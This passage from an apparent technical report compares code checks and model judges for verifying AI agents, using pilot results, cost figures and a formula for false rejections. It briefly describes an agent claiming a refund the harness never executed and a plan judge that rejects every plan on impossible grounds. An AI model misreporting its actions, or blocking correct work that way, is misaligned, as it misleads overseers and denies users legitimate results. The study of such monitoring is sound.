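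Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, reports a larger difference between inside and outside checks. The company Leni runs an agent that edits spreadsheets. After each edit, software recalculates the formulas, and a small, specially trained model compares the results with the task. This check rescued 6 of 400 tasks, and 2 when the model that had made the edits did the comparison instead. These numbers are small and come from Leni's evaluation of its own product.

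An outside check can also fail to help. *Vestrum* (2026), which records attempts to add verification to coding agents, describes a reviewer that ran as a separate model call. The reviewer roughly doubled token use, did not improve the result on any hidden test and introduced a new failure.

### The VReAct pilot

Afoud and Wu tried to measure what each part of such an arrangement contributes. Their pilot used five questions, each of which required four linked facts from a set of 20 paragraphs. The agent was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and the same model acted as planner and judge. Five configurations shared the same tools and scoring:

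| Configuration | Runs | Correct | No answer | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| ReAct with a planner | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Code checks, no planner | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Code checks and a planner | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Code checks, a planner and judges | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Without verification, the agent never finished. It reached the 12-step limit or, with the limit removed, kept calling the same tool until the provider refused further requests. With code checks and no planner, it answered correctly in eight of ten runs and stopped without an answer in the other two.

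Afoud and Wu counted a correction whenever a check rejected an answer and then accepted a different one. Code checks produced eight of the nine corrections. The judge produced the other by rejecting a placeholder the agent had submitted as its answer, which three lines of code could have caught. Afoud and Wu recommend running a judge during development and turning each fault it repeatedly finds into a code check.

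Planning made the results worse. One of the 12 verified runs that followed a plan was correct, compared with 12 of the 15 that did not follow one. A plan with four subtasks left only three steps for each, and a wrong result in one subtask caused errors in later ones. The plan judge rejected all five plans it evaluated, repeatedly on the grounds that they did not guarantee what a search would return, which no plan can do. The harness then ran those questions without a plan, which produced all four correct answers in the last row.

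The study supports few conclusions beyond these runs. The second run of each question with code checks repeated the first exactly, so "eight of ten" means four of five questions. Afoud and Wu report the same exact repetition for code checks with a planner, which is hard to reconcile with one correct answer in ten runs. The verified configurations also included loop controls, one of which blocked identical repeat tool calls. That control alone might have prevented the endless loops, so the improvement may not be due to verification at all. No configuration gave a wrong answer, so the pilot could not test whether the checks catch confident mistakes. One person built all five configurations, and the scoring was not blind.

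Other systems offer some evidence that code checks produce much of the gain. In one small airline experiment, JevAct's code checks alone achieved most of its improvement. In Leni's spreadsheet tasks, though, the verification step added only 1.5 of the 11 percentage points by which the full system beat the bare model. Prompts, tools and other scaffolding accounted for the rest.

### Comparisons that add information

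The shop can learn more by comparing records from different sources than by asking another judge to read the same one.

| Comparison | Source of each side | Fault it exposes | Fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's message and log | Model; harness | The agent announces a refund that the harness never executed | The agent correctly reports a refund for the wrong order |
| Stated decision and requested call | Model; model | The agent decides to refuse, then requests the refund | The agent makes a bad decision and carries it out |
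| Claimed premise and tool result | Model; shop's database | The agent writes that order 4391 arrived 12 days ago | The database has the wrong date, or the argument lacks a premise |

Comparing the decision with the call adds the least, because the model wrote both. The two rarely differed in Wang's poker study, but the comparison is worth making because it takes only a few lines of code.

A check can easily lose its independence. If the agent writes the delivery date into a notes file and the checker reads that file, both sides of the comparison come from the model. Sun and colleagues guard against this by linking every claim about an action to a hash of the recorded tool call. They also fix the list of claims before any check runs, so the results cannot influence what the system tests.

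### Delay, money and wrongly refused work

A code check takes microseconds, while a judge takes from a fraction of a second to minutes. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) measured several common checking methods, including self-criticism and debate between models. A single check made a step take up to 28.9 times as long and cost up to 53.2 times as much, and more expensive methods were not always more accurate. In *Vestrum*, a model that tried to break finished code with its own tests improved results on two tasks but used 18 to 43 times as many tokens.

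Narrow judges are far cheaper than general-purpose models. JevAct's judge cost an estimated $0.0017 or less per airline task, compared with up to $0.023 for GPT-4.1 in the same role. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability instead of written text. Jev was 1.7 percentage points less accurate than GPT-6 but 277 times cheaper, and its median response time was 0.15 seconds.

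A system can also use a cheap judge first and send only uncertain cases to a stronger one. This saves money only if the cheap judge is good enough. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the cheap judge had to send on 92% to 100% of items to meet the accuracy target for those it kept. Sending on the same number of randomly chosen items worked about as well.

Another way to reduce the amount of checking is to check only the most vulnerable steps. Ro and colleagues inserted faults into more than 100 workflows and found that errors in the last step did the most damage, followed by errors in the first. Later steps often corrected mistakes made in the middle. For the refund agent, this suggests checking the choice of customer order and the final `issue_refund` call.

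Sherlock also lets the workflow continue while a check runs, and redoes the affected steps if the check changes the result. This cut running time by up to 48.7%. The refund agent could look up the policy while a judge checks which kettle the customer means, but the harness must hold the payment until the judge finishes.

Every added check can also reject correct work. If four checks each wrongly reject 3% of correct refunds, and their errors are independent, about 11.5% of correct refunds (1 − 0.97⁴) fail at least one check. Out of 1,000 correct refunds, about 115 would need a retry or human review. Reviewing them all at $10 each would cost about $1,150. If the checks tend to err on the same refunds, this cost falls, but faulty refunds are more likely to pass every check.

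JevAct shows how much false rejections depend on tuning. Its first version of the airline code checks flagged 11.3% of correct calls, and one round of repairs reduced this to 1.4%. Its developers switched off another check for airline tasks because it flagged 26% of transfers to a person in runs that had otherwise succeeded. The judge flags a call only when it is very confident. On 260 labelled calls, it wrongly flagged 2 of 159 correct ones but missed 69 of 101 wrong ones.

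A rejection can do further damage if the agent responds by changing correct work. Dastidar gives a formula for the share of correct results after a check and its corrections:

p′ = p · (1 − f · b) + (1 − p) · c · r

The check improves the results only if the agent fixes more faulty results than it spoils correct ones, which means that (1 − p) · c · r must be greater than p · f · b. Here p is the share of results that were correct before the check. The catch rate c is the share of faulty results that the check flags, and r is the chance that the agent then fixes them. The false rejection rate f is the share of correct results that the check flags, and b is the chance that a needless correction spoils a correct result.

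In the spreadsheet tests, the check caught about 20% of failures and the agent fixed about 75% of those, so c · r was 0.15. For an agent that is right 90% of the time, such a check would raise accuracy to 91.5% if it never spoiled a correct result. If needless corrections spoiled more than about 1.7% of correct results, the check would lower accuracy. Rejections can also leave tasks unfinished when the agent finds no permitted alternative.
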